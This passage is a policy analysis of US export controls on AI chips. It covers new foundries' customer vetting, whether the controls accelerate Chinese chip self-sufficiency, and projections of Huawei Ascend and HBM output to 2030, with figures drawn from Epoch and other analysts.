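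American export rules already apply directly to Intel's and Samsung's factories in the United States. Rapidus uses American machines and technology licensed from IBM, so the foreign direct product rule should cover the accelerators it makes. If a new foundry somehow escaped these duties and made 5% of the computing power designed outside China, coverage in 2025 would have been about 91% instead of 95%.

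New foundries are less certain to apply the rules well. TSMC has more orders than it can fill and has experience from the Sophgo affair. A new foundry has no experience of spotting front companies, and it has expensive machines standing idle, much as Samsung had spare HBM in 2024. BIS should therefore review a foundry's customer checks before mass production begins.

With more foundries, a rejected customer also has more places to try. BIS receives quarterly reports on some of the orders foundries accept, but a rejected order could be just as informative. Foundries could be required to report the suspicious orders they refuse within a few days, so that BIS could warn other foundries without revealing one company's trade secrets to its rivals. A treaty would need fuller production counts, and Japan would have to agree to those as well.

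### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-supply?

Critics argue that each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to use Chinese chips. The makers of those chips then gain money and experience, and eventually the factories under US rules matter less. Supporters reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, and that controls on chipmaking equipment keep that industry from catching up.

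The critics have good evidence that demand has shifted. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose sharply after 2022, when the United States introduced its broad chip controls. Epoch describes a possible feedback loop in software, in which Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips help Huawei find and fix weaknesses in its own. DeepSeek shows how this might work. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek later gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model to prepare software for it. Prices for Huawei's 950PR chip reportedly rose by about 20% as orders came in.

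Supporters of US controls can argue that Beijing would have created demand for Chinese chips anyway. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects China to restrict American chips to protect companies such as Huawei, and argues that selling China more Nvidia hardware would therefore do little to slow those companies. China has refused some American chips, including the H20, but McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If so, the refusals are not strong enough evidence of a plan to protect Huawei to support the think tank's argument.

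The case for equipment controls is stronger because it is based on what factories can make. McGuire expects the performance gap between the best American and Chinese AI chips to grow from about five times in late 2025 to 17 times by late 2027, and Epoch's projection is similar. Both attribute much of Huawei's weakness to the controls.

Huawei's share of world AI chip output is a rough test of whether the enforcement point is becoming less effective. By Epoch's figures, it was 3.4% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025, and it should be about 2.5% in 2026 if total output grows as assumed. On these figures, Chinese production grows over the three years, but no faster than production elsewhere.

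The critics' prediction looks better when judged by where the parts come from. Nearly all the HBM in Huawei's 2025 accelerators was foreign. In 2026, about 990,000 Ascend accelerators should have Chinese memory, and most or all of their dies should come from SMIC. Together they would have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s. China's self-sufficient output would then have grown in a year from almost nothing to more than half of Huawei's total. The controls probably sped up this change, but they also kept the output small.

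The two kinds of control can also work against each other. Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC could devote more wafers to AI because companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo had their phone chips made at TSMC. The November 2026 rule may send some of those orders to SMIC. That would bring SMIC more customers and practice, which supports the critics' argument, but it would leave fewer wafers for Ascend chips. The loss won't matter much while memory limits Ascend production, but it could later.

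Epoch expects that limit to ease. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. By then, the weaker performance of each chip would increasingly limit Huawei too. Huawei plans to address this by stacking two or more layers of logic, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic dies in 2028, on a much denser process.

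Epoch considers an optimistic case for 2030 in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year. If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level of about 100 million and no other non-Chinese company made any AI chips, coverage would be between 85% and 89%. If Huawei produced 18 million and other Chinese designers made a third of China's total, coverage would fall to about 79%. Real coverage should be higher, because Nvidia and its American rivals will keep growing.

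How close China gets to making AI chips without these suppliers depends partly on gaps in the equipment controls. According to Epoch, the United States restricts some of Lam Research's tools for etching the vertical connections in stacked chips, but comparable tools from Japan's Tokyo Electron remain available. Most of the machines for bonding stacked dies are also uncontrolled. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of such machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Patel and colleagues add that when the United States restricts a new type of tool, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to follow, if they follow at all, which gives Chinese factories time to stock up.
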